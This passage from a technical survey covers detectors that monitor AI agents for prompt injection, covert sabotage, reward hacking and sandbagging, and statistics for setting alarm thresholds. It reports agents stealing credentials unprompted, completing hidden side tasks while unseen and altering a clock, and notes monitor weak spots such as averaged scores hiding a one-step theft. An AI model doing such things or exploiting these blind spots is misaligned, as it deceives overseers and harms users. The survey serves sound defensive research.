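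Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, use class weights in a detector that learns from both kinds of label at once. DriftNet reads the record of a run and looks for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an agent retrieves. One output gives the probability that an attack took over the agent. The other assigns each step one of four labels: benign, injection point (the tool result contains the attacker's instruction), hijacked (the action serves the attacker) or failed injection (the agent met the instruction and did not follow it). Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

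*L* = *L*(trajectory) + *L*(steps)

In the step loss, the weights are roughly inversely proportional to how common each label is:

| Step label | Share of steps | Weight | Share × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 72.7% | 0.08 | 5.8 |
| Injection point | 7.8% | 0.76 | 5.9 |
| Hijacked | 17.4% | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Failed injection | 2.1% | 2.81 | 5.9 |

Each class therefore has about the same total influence, and one failed-injection step counts about 35 times as much as one benign step.

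The test set had 1,722 trajectories and shared no task templates with the training set. DriftNet flagged 763 of the 775 trajectories in which an attack had succeeded (98.5%) and 14 of the other 947 (1.5%). It flagged none of the 218 in which the agent had resisted an attack. The F1 for each of the four step labels was at least 0.98. A simple classifier that counted surface features, such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients, caught 57.9% of the successful attacks. DriftNet has fewer than two million trainable parameters and uses a separate, fixed model to turn each step's text into a vector.

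These figures probably overstate DriftNet's performance. One language model wrote all the trajectories, and each is set in a fictional world of names and companies that tends to go with a particular label. Looking up the most common label for each world gives 86.9% accuracy, against 55.0% for always guessing the more common label overall. Some of the trajectory-level performance could therefore come from recognising names. Names don't reveal which step went wrong, so they are less likely to explain the step-level results. Pinjari and Saint-Germain don't report a version trained on only one of the two outputs, so it is unclear whether learning both helped either one. DriftNet also reads the steps after the one it is labelling, so these results don't show how well it would label an action before the agent takes it. It covers only injected instructions. The migration agent stole the credentials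 unprompted, so the correct trajectory label for that run would be "not compromised".

### Learning that an attack is present instead of whether it works

DriftNet has separate labels for resisted and successful attacks. Without that distinction, a detector can reduce its training loss by learning to recognise attacks, regardless of how the agent responds.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested detectors on an agent powered by Qwen2.5-7B. The agent did office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material such as emails and calendar entries. In 141 of the 280 runs, the agent met an attack and called a tool that could carry it out. In another 99, it met an attack but did not call such a tool, and the remaining 40 had no attack. Each run had three steps, and any unsafe call came at the third. The detectors had to predict that call from the first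 two steps.

Sinha first trained the detectors on the 141 unsafe runs against all the others. A simple probe of the agent's internal activations separated resisted attacks from clean runs perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC for predicting which attacked runs would turn unsafe was only 0.672. It raised an alarm before the third step in all 141 unsafe runs and in all 99 runs where the agent resisted the attack.

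Retraining the same type of probe on the 240 attacked runs alone raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763. A stronger logistic-regression probe reached 0.853, but the main comparison does not include this probe trained on the original data, so some of the extra gain may come from the better classifier. A word-frequency classifier that read only the visible text did just as well, at 0.855. When no user task appeared in both the training and test data, the logistic-regression probe averaged 0.795 and the word-frequency classifier 0.780. The signal was therefore present in the visible text, but training on the original data had not taught the probe to detect it well.

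Two other agent models behaved differently under mixed training. The last column uses the stronger probe.

| Agent model | Mixed training: attacked or clean? | Mixed training: will the agent comply? | Attacked runs only: will the agent comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

For Mistral, the probe predicted compliance fairly well and usually gave resisted attacks lower scores than clean runs. Of the 353 runs without an unsafe call, 313 contained a resisted attack, so the mixed training set was already close to an attacked-only one. All three experiments used short runs from one benchmark. The retraining data contained no clean runs, and Sinha did not measure how often the retrained detectors would raise false alarms on ordinary work.

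### StepGuard's matched runs and adjustable weights

Each unsafe run in StepGuard's training data has safe versions with the same prefix, which makes the detector less likely to learn to flag every suspicious history. Zheng and colleagues generated 10,815 records, about 73% of them safe, and drew 7,000 training examples from them, half safe and half unsafe. The detector judges a proposed action in half of the examples and a complete trajectory in the other half.

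Two tests each measured the effect of one part of the training data, with the number of examples held fixed. Adding labelled prefixes from the middle of runs raised average accuracy on complete trajectories from 80.4% to 83.8%, which suggests that labels on partial runs also help a detector judge finished ones. Adding harmless runs that used the same tools raised F1 on one set of single actions from 69.2 to 75.2. No test left out the matched safe versions, so their contribution is unknown. The finished detector still relied on the shortcut to some extent. Of its 307 false alarms, 79 were cases where the agent had handled something suspicious safely, and 134 were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

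Training on balanced data did not make the detector equally accurate on safe and unsafe cases either. After learning to imitate 3,000 correct responses, half of them to safe cases, it was right on 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues corrected this with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The detector writes eight responses to the same input, and each earns half a point for the right verdict and another half if it also names the right type of risk. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The size of the change depends on the response's advantage *A*, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

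Their version, Balance-GRPO, multiplies the advantage by two weights:

*A*′ = *c* × *ω* × *A*

The weight *c* is larger for the class with fewer examples in the batch. The weight *ω* rises above 1 for the class the detector currently gets wrong more often, relative to a chosen target gap. If the target gap is zero and accuracy on safe cases is 20 points lower than on the other class, *ω* for safe cases is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. As the gap closes, *ω* returns to 1.

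| Training | Accuracy on safe cases | Accuracy on unsafe cases | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| GRPO with 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| GRPO with fixed weights favouring safe cases | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.2% |

The four reinforcement-learning methods score within a point of each other overall. Those with fewer errors on one class mostly have more on the other, much as if a threshold had been moved. *J*, calculated from these figures, is 63.6 for ordinary GRPO and 64.8 for Balance-GRPO.

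A better balance can still matter a good deal in use. When the detector checked a live agent's tool calls, replacing ordinary GRPO with Balance-GRPO raised the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Without any detector, the agent completed 89.7% of the tasks and 25.1% of attacks succeeded. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs openly malicious requests with harmless ones, StepGuard cut the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

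### Which decision gets the credit

Each of StepGuard's training examples has one verdict and one reward. StepSafe's reinforcement learning instead replays recorded runs one action at a time. If the detector answers "continue", it moves to the next recorded action, and if it answers "ask" or "stop", the replay ends. Each run is replayed eight times, and the method has to assign credit to each decision in each replay.

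Suppose all eight replays get through five harmless steps without a false alarm. The sixth action is harmful, and two replays stop it while six let it through. The step-level reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The trajectory-level reward is 1 if the replay stops the harmful action and −1 if it doesn't. The table shows the resulting advantages before any division by the standard deviation.

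| Method | Harmless step, replay later stops the harm | Harmless step, replay later misses it | Correct stop | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward per trajectory | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Step rewards, compared across the run | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| Hybrid | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Step rewards, compared at the same prefix | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | −0.57 |

With one reward per trajectory, training penalises every step of the six replays that miss the harm, including the five steps where "continue" was correct. These updates cancel out across the eight replays, so they mostly add noise rather than a consistent error, which may be why the method still works moderately well.

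Naive step rewards remove that penalty but compare each decision with the average over all 48 decisions in the run. That average is high because 40 of the decisions were easy, so each routine "continue" gets a small push. These pushes total 10, while the two correct stops get only 0.5 between them. GiGPO, the hybrid, compares decisions made at the same point but scores each one by everything that happens afterwards. In a replay, that depends on the detector's later decisions, so in this example GiGPO gives the same numbers as the trajectory-level reward.

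Gu and colleagues' own method, SAPO, compares a response only with other responses to the same prefix, using only the score for that decision. At the harmless steps, all eight responses are equally good, so none is reinforced. At the sixth step, the two correct stops are strongly reinforced. SAPO also gives "continue" steps and intervention steps half the total weight each, however many there are of either. Its scores depend on the landmarks. Before the boundary, "ask" scores higher than "stop", while at the last preventable step only "stop" receives any credit.

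They trained the same model with each method, without the imitation stage:

| Method | Harms missed | Safe runs unflagged | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward per trajectory | 31.5% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
| Step rewards, compared across the run | 34.8% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
| Hybrid (GiGPO) | 38.3% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| Same prefix (SAPO) | 26.4% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

Step scores helped only when the method compared each decision with alternatives at the same prefix. Naively scoring every step did nearly five points worse than giving each trajectory a single reward. This agrees with the imitation experiment, where the model learned less from 22,000 labelled steps than from 2,400 selected ones.

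SAPO beat the trajectory-level reward by only 1.6 points, and the paper gives no spread across repeated training runs for these four methods. Three runs of the complete StepSafe method had a standard deviation of 0.8. SAPO also uses different class weights from the others, so the comparison at the same prefix may not explain all of its advantage, and it flagged the most safe runs. As the paper describes it, even the trajectory-level reward depended on whether the detector intervened inside the labelled window, so the experiment does not test step labels against trajectory labels. Replacing SAPO's graded scores with right-or-wrong ones barely changed *J*, at 41.0, although it affected when the detector stopped the agent.

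SAPO had a larger effect after the imitation stage, raising *J* from 46.2 to 51.9. But in a test on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same tasks, the detector got both runs right in 68.2% of pairs, down from 70.9%, because it more often flagged both as unsafe.

Comparing responses at the same prefix also provides no training signal when all eight are wrong in the same way, because none is better than the others. At the start of reinforcement learning, this happened for 5.0% of a sample of 4,111 prefixes. For another 54.8%, all eight responses were already right.

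Gu and colleagues therefore added a second training signal from a teacher, a copy of the model that is given extra information. Training favours the words in the detector's reasoning that this information makes more likely. The teacher sees the step's label. At unsafe steps it also gets a description of the violation, and at safe steps it can get rules that the model has written about its own past false alarms. A rule is kept only if it leads the model to mark as safe at least half of a sample of the false alarms it was based on, and none of the known violations used to check it. With this addition, the share of correct pairs rose to 75.5% and *J* to 53.0.

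### Training a detector to forecast

Xiong and colleagues use labelled prefixes to train a detector, VANGUARD, that first writes a short forecast of how the run will continue, then gives a verdict based on the prefix and the forecast. Training rewards the verdict for matching the label in the required format. Half of the forecast's reward depends on how well it agrees with a summary of what happened next, and half on whether it leads to correct verdicts. Because the prefixes come from selected decision points, routine steps don't dominate the data, and only 45% of the examples are safe.

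Averaged over four benchmarks, attacks or other unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.1% of runs with VANGUARD, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with no defence. With VANGUARD, the agent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, the same as with no defence. The other three benchmarks report only unsafe outcomes, so a detector could improve its results on them just by blocking more.

The ablations covered three of the benchmarks, where VANGUARD averaged 7.2%. Removing forecasting from training raised that average to 14.9% and cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 52.6%. Training the forecasts and verdicts separately, without rewarding forecasts for their usefulness, was worse still for safety, at 25.4%. As with StepSafe, how training used the labels made a large difference.

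### Released detectors in the role of a live monitor

Gu and colleagues also compared StepSafe with existing detectors on 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks. Two of these detectors, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, are designed for whole trajectories. *AgentDoG* (2026) defines its task as deciding whether an agent behaved unsafely at any point in its run.

In the comparison, every detector worked as a live monitor. It received each prefix of a run with the next proposed action, and a single alarm flagged the whole run. AgentDoG got its usual trajectory prompt, with the prefix in place of a finished run, and StepGuard got its prompt for single steps. For ShieldAgent, the appendix gives only the general rule that published detectors kept their own prompts and settings. The two general-purpose models used the StepSafe prompt. "Harms missed" leaves out ATBench, which has no harm-step labels here.

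| Detector | Harms missed | Safe runs unflagged | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% | 34.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent missed few harms because they flagged most runs, safe or not. StepGuard flagged far fewer safe runs but missed about a third of the harms. StepSafe's lead over StepGuard reflects more than a different balance between missed harms and false alarms. When Gu and colleagues increased the reward for correctly continuing, StepSafe missed 32.4% of harms, almost the same as StepGuard, and left 84.3% of safe runs unflagged. The two general-purpose models did even better without any training on these labelled steps, though they are presumably much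 larger.

A detector trained on completed trajectories performs worse when it is used step by step. Zheng and colleagues ran AgentDoG and StepGuard on complete ATBench trajectories, so step-by-step and whole-trajectory use can be compared on one benchmark. The first column of results below is calculated from their published accuracy and F1.

| Detector | *J* on ATBench, one verdict on the complete run | *J* on ATBench, step by step |
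| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDoG | 24 | 0.6 |
| StepGuard | 42 | 34.0 |

When the detectors judged every step, AgentDoG lost nearly all of its modest ability to tell safe runs from unsafe ones, and StepGuard lost about a fifth of its score. Judging every step gave both more chances to raise a false alarm, so that alone doesn't explain why AgentDoG lost so much more. It also doesn't explain all of AgentDoG's false alarms, because by the same calculation AgentDoG flagged about 60% of ATBench's safe runs even when it read them whole.

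Results on single actions are consistent with this. AgentDoG correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. On complete trajectories, its average accuracy was higher than that of the general-purpose model it was built from (74.1% against 70.5%), but on single actions it was much lower (52.5% against 79.3%). The prompts differed, so training may not account for the whole change. The drop on single actions is probably because AgentDoG learned to judge everything in the record, not just the proposed action.

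## Catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, per step and per trajectory

A detector can catch more misbehaviour by raising more alarms, so researchers often fix the false-positive rate before they compare catch rates. They score benign cases and find the threshold at which the allowed share would set off an alarm. Then they score the bad cases and count how many reach that threshold.

If the allowed false-positive rate is 1%, ten of 1,000 benign trajectories may set off an alarm, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest benign score. If 85 of 100 bad trajectories reach that threshold, the detector has a catch rate of 85% at that false-positive rate.

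Setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate requires scores with enough distinct values. Suppose 3% of benign runs score 8 or more out of 10, and 9% score 7 or more. No whole-number threshold then gives a false-positive rate of 5%. METR found that the language models it tested on MALT rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

### METR's 5% threshold

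METR uses this procedure in SHUSHCAST, a prototype evaluation of whether agents can complete a secret side task without being caught. The agent has an ordinary software task and, in some runs, a side task such as installing a package with a known vulnerability. The detector reads the transcript without the side-task instructions and gives a probability that the agent was pursuing something other than the main task. For each pair of agent and detector, METR sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of "innocent" runs, where the agent had only the main task. For one pair with GPT-5 as the detector, the threshold was only 0.12, so the scores can't be read as literal probabilities.

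At this false-positive rate, detectors caught GPT-5 in 52% of the runs where it completed the side task, averaged over all the detectors. When they could also read its reasoning, they caught it in 80%.

METR used the same 5% false-positive rate for MALT because that is roughly the share of runs its staff have time to review during an evaluation. The detectors read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk for context. On the manually reviewed runs, the best detectors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so the 87% figure could vary between about 80% and 92% by chance alone.

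The test was also easier than real monitoring because a detector looking for reward hacking had to distinguish it only from benign runs. When METR added runs with other kinds of bad behaviour, performance dropped. Detectors also missed some obvious cases. One gave a score of 0 to the run in which the agent altered the clock.

### Averaging the catch rate over a range

A catch rate at one threshold gives no information about nearby thresholds. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, therefore use a partial AUROC. Reviewers would drown in alarms at most of the false-positive rates that an ordinary AUROC covers, so the partial version covers only rates from 0 to 20%:

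partial AUROC = (1/0.2) ∫ *C*(*f*) d*f*, for *f* from 0 to 0.2

Here *C*(*f*) is the share of bad trajectories caught at a false-positive rate of *f*, so the score is the average catch rate over that range. A perfect detector scores 1. A random detector catches bad trajectories at the same rate as it flags benign ones, so its average over the range is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary AUROC.

Storf and colleagues chose prompts for their detectors using two sets of synthetic trajectories. They then tested the detectors on 7,500 trajectories of agents working in sandboxes, half of which contained sabotage. The detectors chosen on the two sets scored 0.853 and 0.866, an average catch rate of about 86%. A detector can reach this average and still perform poorly at the strictest thresholds. For example, one that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and 91% of bad runs at every higher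 rate would also score 0.86.

The result also applies only to successful sabotage. Storf and colleagues excluded about 49% of the runs with sabotage instructions because the agent didn't complete the side task.

### One per cent of steps and one per cent of trajectories

All the rates so far are shares of trajectories. A false-positive limit of 1% of steps is much looser than one of 1% of trajectories. For example, 1,000 benign trajectories of 12 steps each contain 12,000 steps, so a 1% rate per step allows 120 false alarms, which could affect up to 120 trajectories. A 1% rate per trajectory allows false alarms in only ten.

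Suppose every benign step has the same chance *a* of setting off a false alarm, regardless of what happened at the other steps. A run of *T* steps then has no false alarm with probability (1 − *a*)^*T*, and the share of benign runs with at least one is:

1 − (1 − *a*)^*T*

Claude Code's auto mode uses Anthropic's detector in place of permission prompts. Auto mode had a 0.4% false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The middle row of the table applies the formula to that rate.

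| False-positive rate per step | 12-step runs with a false alarm | 50-step runs | 200-step runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.4% | 4.7% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.005% | 0.06% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of 200-step runs, the false-positive rate per step has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/200), or about 0.005%. That is one false alarm in 20,000 steps, about 1/80 of auto mode's reported rate.

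*T* should count only the steps the detector checks. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without calling the detector, and it is unclear whether the 10,000 calls include these actions. If they don't, and only four calls in a 12-step run reach the detector, the chance of a false alarm in that run is 1.6%, not 4.7%.

A false alarm in auto mode also causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code hands over to the user, or stops if there is no user, only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 80,000 runs of 200 steps.

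### False alarms that come in clusters

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. An agent may try a similar command after one is blocked. A detector that reads the whole prefix may react to the same harmless event at every later step. Some tasks, such as changing access permissions on a server, also involve many actions that resemble misbehaviour.

Clustering puts the same number of false alarms into fewer runs. The exact relation is:

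share of runs with a false alarm = average alarms per run / average alarms per affected run

At 0.4% per step, a 200-step run has 0.8 false alarms on average. If false alarms are independent, runs with at least one have about 1.45 on average, which gives the 55% of runs affected in the table. If affected runs average four instead, only 20% of runs are affected. But three blocks in a row then become much more likely than the one in 80,000 expected under independence, so clustering can reduce the number of affected runs while increasing the number of interruptions for the user.

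Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block. At 0.4% per call, the formula gives 10% for sessions of 26 calls. If Gusto's sessions typically have more checked calls than that, either the blocks cluster or the rate is below 0.4%. The 10% figure isn't enough to tell which, because it includes correct blocks and Anthropic has changed the detector since its first measurements.

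### Catch rates have a unit too

Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions. This rate is per action, and because it comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a second test, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the detector had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

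In a later study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length. Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate with the 89% figure, so some of the difference from its earlier figures could come from a stricter detector.

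A trajectory-level catch rate is usually higher than a step-level one because the detector has several chances to flag a bad run. If a run has four bad steps and the detector independently catches half of all bad steps, it flags the run 94% of the time. At the trajectory level, false alarms on the harmless steps of a bad run also count as catches. A detector that flagged 0.4% of steps at random would catch 55% of bad 200-step runs. It would also flag 55% of benign runs of that length, so fixing the trajectory-level false-positive rate shows that it is no better than chance, provided that the benign runs are as long as the bad ones.

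### Pooling and the effect of length

A detector that raises an alarm whenever a step reaches the threshold effectively scores each run by its highest-scoring step. Other pooling rules give the same run a different score. The table reuses the invented step scores for the migration run from the discussion of training, where copying the credentials scored 0.5 and sending them scored 0.8. The last column shows the same four bad steps in a 200-step run where every other step scores 0.1.

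| Pooling rule | Score over 12 steps | Score over 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 95th percentile | 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the convention | 0.10 |

In the longer run, the theft barely raises the average and doesn't change the 95th percentile at all, because the ten highest of 200 scores can rise without affecting it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) nevertheless prefers the 95th percentile to the maximum for attacks that misuse ordinary tools, because one badly scored step can determine the maximum. The paper also found the percentile more stable across models. The percentile is a reasonable choice when the suspicious behaviour takes up more than a twentieth of the run, but a theft can take one step.

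The maximum has the opposite weakness. It tends to grow with run length, even in benign runs, because each extra step is another chance of a high score. If benign steps score uniformly between 0 and 1, the median highest score is 0.94 for a 12-step run and 0.997 for a 200-step run.

A useless detector can look good when bad runs are longer than benign ones. Suppose the bad runs in a test set have 200 steps, the benign ones have 50, and a run is flagged if any of its steps is flagged. A detector that flags 0.4% of steps at random then catches 55% of bad runs at a false-positive rate of 18%.

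In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found a strong length effect in real runs. They monitored an agent on 361 desktop tasks for task failure, not for misbehaviour. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, and the agent's output token count predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802. A combination of eight signals, including how unusual the agent's steps and screens were, reached 0.828, but the difference could be due to chance.

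Length can also lower a score for technical reasons. SHUSHCAST gives a score of 0 to any transcript too long for the detector to process. This affected 23% of runs for the detector based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that detector could not catch them however obvious the side task was.

### Calibrating on whole benign runs

If the limit on false alarms applies to trajectories, the threshold has to be set using trajectories. For a detector that can raise an alarm at any step, this means recording the highest score in each benign trajectory and setting the threshold so that only 1% of these maxima reach it. This works without assuming that steps are independent, because each maximum already reflects the trajectory's length and any clustering of scores within it.

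*ConfGuard* (2026) compares the two kinds of calibration for a monitor of AI agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor reads sensor data in successive time windows, with a target of wrongly abstaining on at most 5% of them. Each decision can affect later ones because a window enters the monitor's history only if it passes. On two sets of engine data, thresholds calibrated on separate windows missed the target, while thresholds calibrated on whole trajectories met it. A third dataset had only two trajectories, and the method needed 19.

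Calibrating on whole runs controls the overall false-positive rate only for the mix of run lengths in the calibration set. If steps are independent, a threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of 12-step runs gives them in 15% of 200-step runs. Even when the mix matches, long runs get most of the false alarms. If half the benign runs have 12 steps and half have 200, an overall rate of 1% means about 0.1% for the short runs and 1.9% for the long ones.

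Separate thresholds for short and long runs would even out their false-positive rates. They would also let the detector catch more in short runs, where the shared threshold is stricter than it needs to be. But each group would need enough benign runs to set its threshold, and a run's final length isn't known while it is in progress, though a live detector can use the number of steps so far.

### Sequential testing with E-valuator

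E-valuator, the method Sadhuka and colleagues developed to predict task failure, does this with a sequential test, which is a statistical test that remains valid when someone checks the result after every step. It takes the scores *S*₁ to *S*ₜ from an existing detector and converts them into a ratio:

*M*ₜ = *p*(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ | run fails) / *p*(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ | run succeeds)

If *M*ₜ is 4, the sequence of scores so far is four times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. E-valuator estimates this ratio by training a small classifier for each step number on runs with known outcomes. If half of those runs succeeded and the classifier for step 5 gives the current run a 20% chance of success, then *M*₅ = 0.8/0.2 = 4.

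If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold without further data. The chance that *M*ₜ ever reaches 1/*α* in a successful run would be at most *α*, however long the run, so a threshold of 100 would keep false alarms to at most 1%. But the ratios are estimates, and Sadhuka and colleagues found that a version of this rule exceeded its false-alarm limit on several datasets. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest *M*ₜ in each, sorts these values, and picks one high enough to allow for sampling error.

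The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of calibration runs, at most a share *α* of future successful runs will ever set off an alarm. This requires the calibration runs and future successful runs to be independent draws from the same distribution, with correct labels. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The guarantee no longer holds if the company gives its agent a new model or longer tasks. It also doesn't cover the catch rate, since a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

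The method also needs a minimum number of successful runs:

*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

For *α* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, the minimum is 299 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues used a stricter split in their experiments, setting *α* to nine-tenths of the overall limit and *δ* to one-tenth. For an overall limit of 1%, this would require 765 successful runs.

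They tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks with three agents. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all six, and no other method that stayed within the limit caught more failures. These are the results on one question-answering set with a limit of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
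| Threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Original scores, threshold calibrated on whole runs | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows overstate E-valuator's advantage. Both methods were allowed to flag up to 40% of successful runs, but E-valuator flagged 31% and the other method flagged far fewer. The other method would presumably have caught more failures if it had flagged as many successful runs as E-valuator did. A 40% limit is also far too loose for most misbehaviour detectors. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful runs as a future use.

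*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to E-valuator. It compared two versions of E-valuator with a single threshold on the original scores, calibrated on whole sequences. On mathematics problems, the threshold performed about as well and raised alarms earlier. On two sets of harmful content, the threshold caught more on one and E-valuator caught more on the other. One version of E-valuator also exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% with one of the models. Calibrating on whole sequences therefore seems to matter more than converting the scores into ratios.

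Kumar and colleagues use a different running score, called CUSUM:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

Here *S*ₜ measures how unusual step *t* is. Several mildly unusual steps in a row can add up to an alarm, while ordinary steps bring the total back towards zero. With a threshold calibrated on successful runs and a 10% limit on false positives, this method caught 42.3% of failures and flagged 6.6% of successful runs. In a direct comparison in live use at the same limit, it caught 41% of failures, while counting tokens caught 34%.

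### Bad runs in the benign set

All of these methods assume that the runs used for calibration are really benign. Suppose 6% of them are bad, which is the error rate METR expects in MALT's unreviewed runs. If the detector has a true false-positive rate of 1% and catches 85% of bad runs, the measured false-positive rate is:

0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 85% ≈ 6.0%

Five-sixths of the apparent false alarms are then correct. The hidden bad runs are probably harder to detect than most, since one search has already missed them. But even if the detector catches only 30% of them, the measured false-positive rate is 2.7%, nearly three times the true one.

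Setting a threshold with these labels does more damage than reporting a wrong rate. To bring the measured rate down to 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold until the detector flags at most 1% of the whole set. Even if every flagged run is a hidden bad run, the detector catches only a sixth of the hidden bad runs. Detectors that are better at recognising this kind of misbehaviour need their thresholds raised further.

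Benign runs mislabelled as bad, for instance because the agent refused its sabotage instruction, lower the measured catch rate. If 20% of the runs labelled bad are benign, a detector that catches 90% of real misbehaviour and flags 1% of benign runs has a measured catch rate of 72%.

Per-action rates have the same weakness. A rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls means about 40 blocked calls. If ten of those were dangerous, the actual false-positive rate would be 0.3%.

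### How many benign runs a low rate requires

A detector that raises no alarms on a set of benign runs may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no alarms in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. MonitoringBenchHonest has 550 benign trajectories, so the limit for a detector that raises no alarms on them is about 0.55%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign trajectories with no false alarms.

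Steps are easier to collect than trajectories, but the per-step false-positive rate also has to be lower. No false alarms in 10,000 independent tool calls would show only that the rate per call is below about 0.03%, and at 0.03%, about 6% of 200-step runs would still contain a false alarm. Calls from the same session also resemble each other, so 10,000 calls from a few hundred sessions provide less evidence than 10,000 independent ones.

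The threshold is uncertain for the same reason. With 120 innocent runs, METR's 5% threshold depends on only about six of them. If a threshold is set at the sixth-highest score, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. METR chose 5% partly because a lower rate would need many more innocent runs. With the threshold fixed, its intervals for the share of agents that escaped detection were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When METR recalculated the threshold for each random resample of its data, some of them widened to about 50 points.

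### When misbehaviour is rare

The share of alarms that are real matters most to a reviewer, and it falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer. The table shows 100,000 trajectories and a detector that catches 85% of bad trajectories and flags 1% of benign ones.

| Share of runs that are bad | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 900 | 90% |
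| 1 in 100 | 850 | 990 | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 or 9 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Test sets usually have far more misbehaviour than real use, often in half of all runs, so the share of alarms that are correct in a test is a poor guide to the share in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from existing detectors on two benchmarks. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe trajectories, depending on the detector and benchmark. These figures are the share of alarms that are false, although the paper calls them a high false-positive rate. The same detectors would have a higher share of false alarms wherever misbehaviour is rarer.

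Yan and colleagues couldn't reliably separate real alarms from false ones by raising the threshold, because the two often had similar scores. They instead trained a second model to rank the alarms by how likely each was to be false. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, this ranking found a third more false alarms than the best existing method of its kind.

If one trajectory in 1,000 is bad and a company wants at least half of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches 85% of bad trajectories needs a false-positive rate of about 0.085% per trajectory. Confirming that rate would take about 3,500 benign trajectories without a false alarm. OpenAI's internal monitor raises moderate-severity alerts much less often than that. IT Brief Australia reported about 1,000 of them in tens of millions of trajectories, or at most one per 10,000. The false-positive rate for those alerts can't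 be much higher than 0.01%, but without a catch rate at the same threshold, nobody can tell how much misbehaviour the monitor misses.

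## Whether the alarm came at the right step

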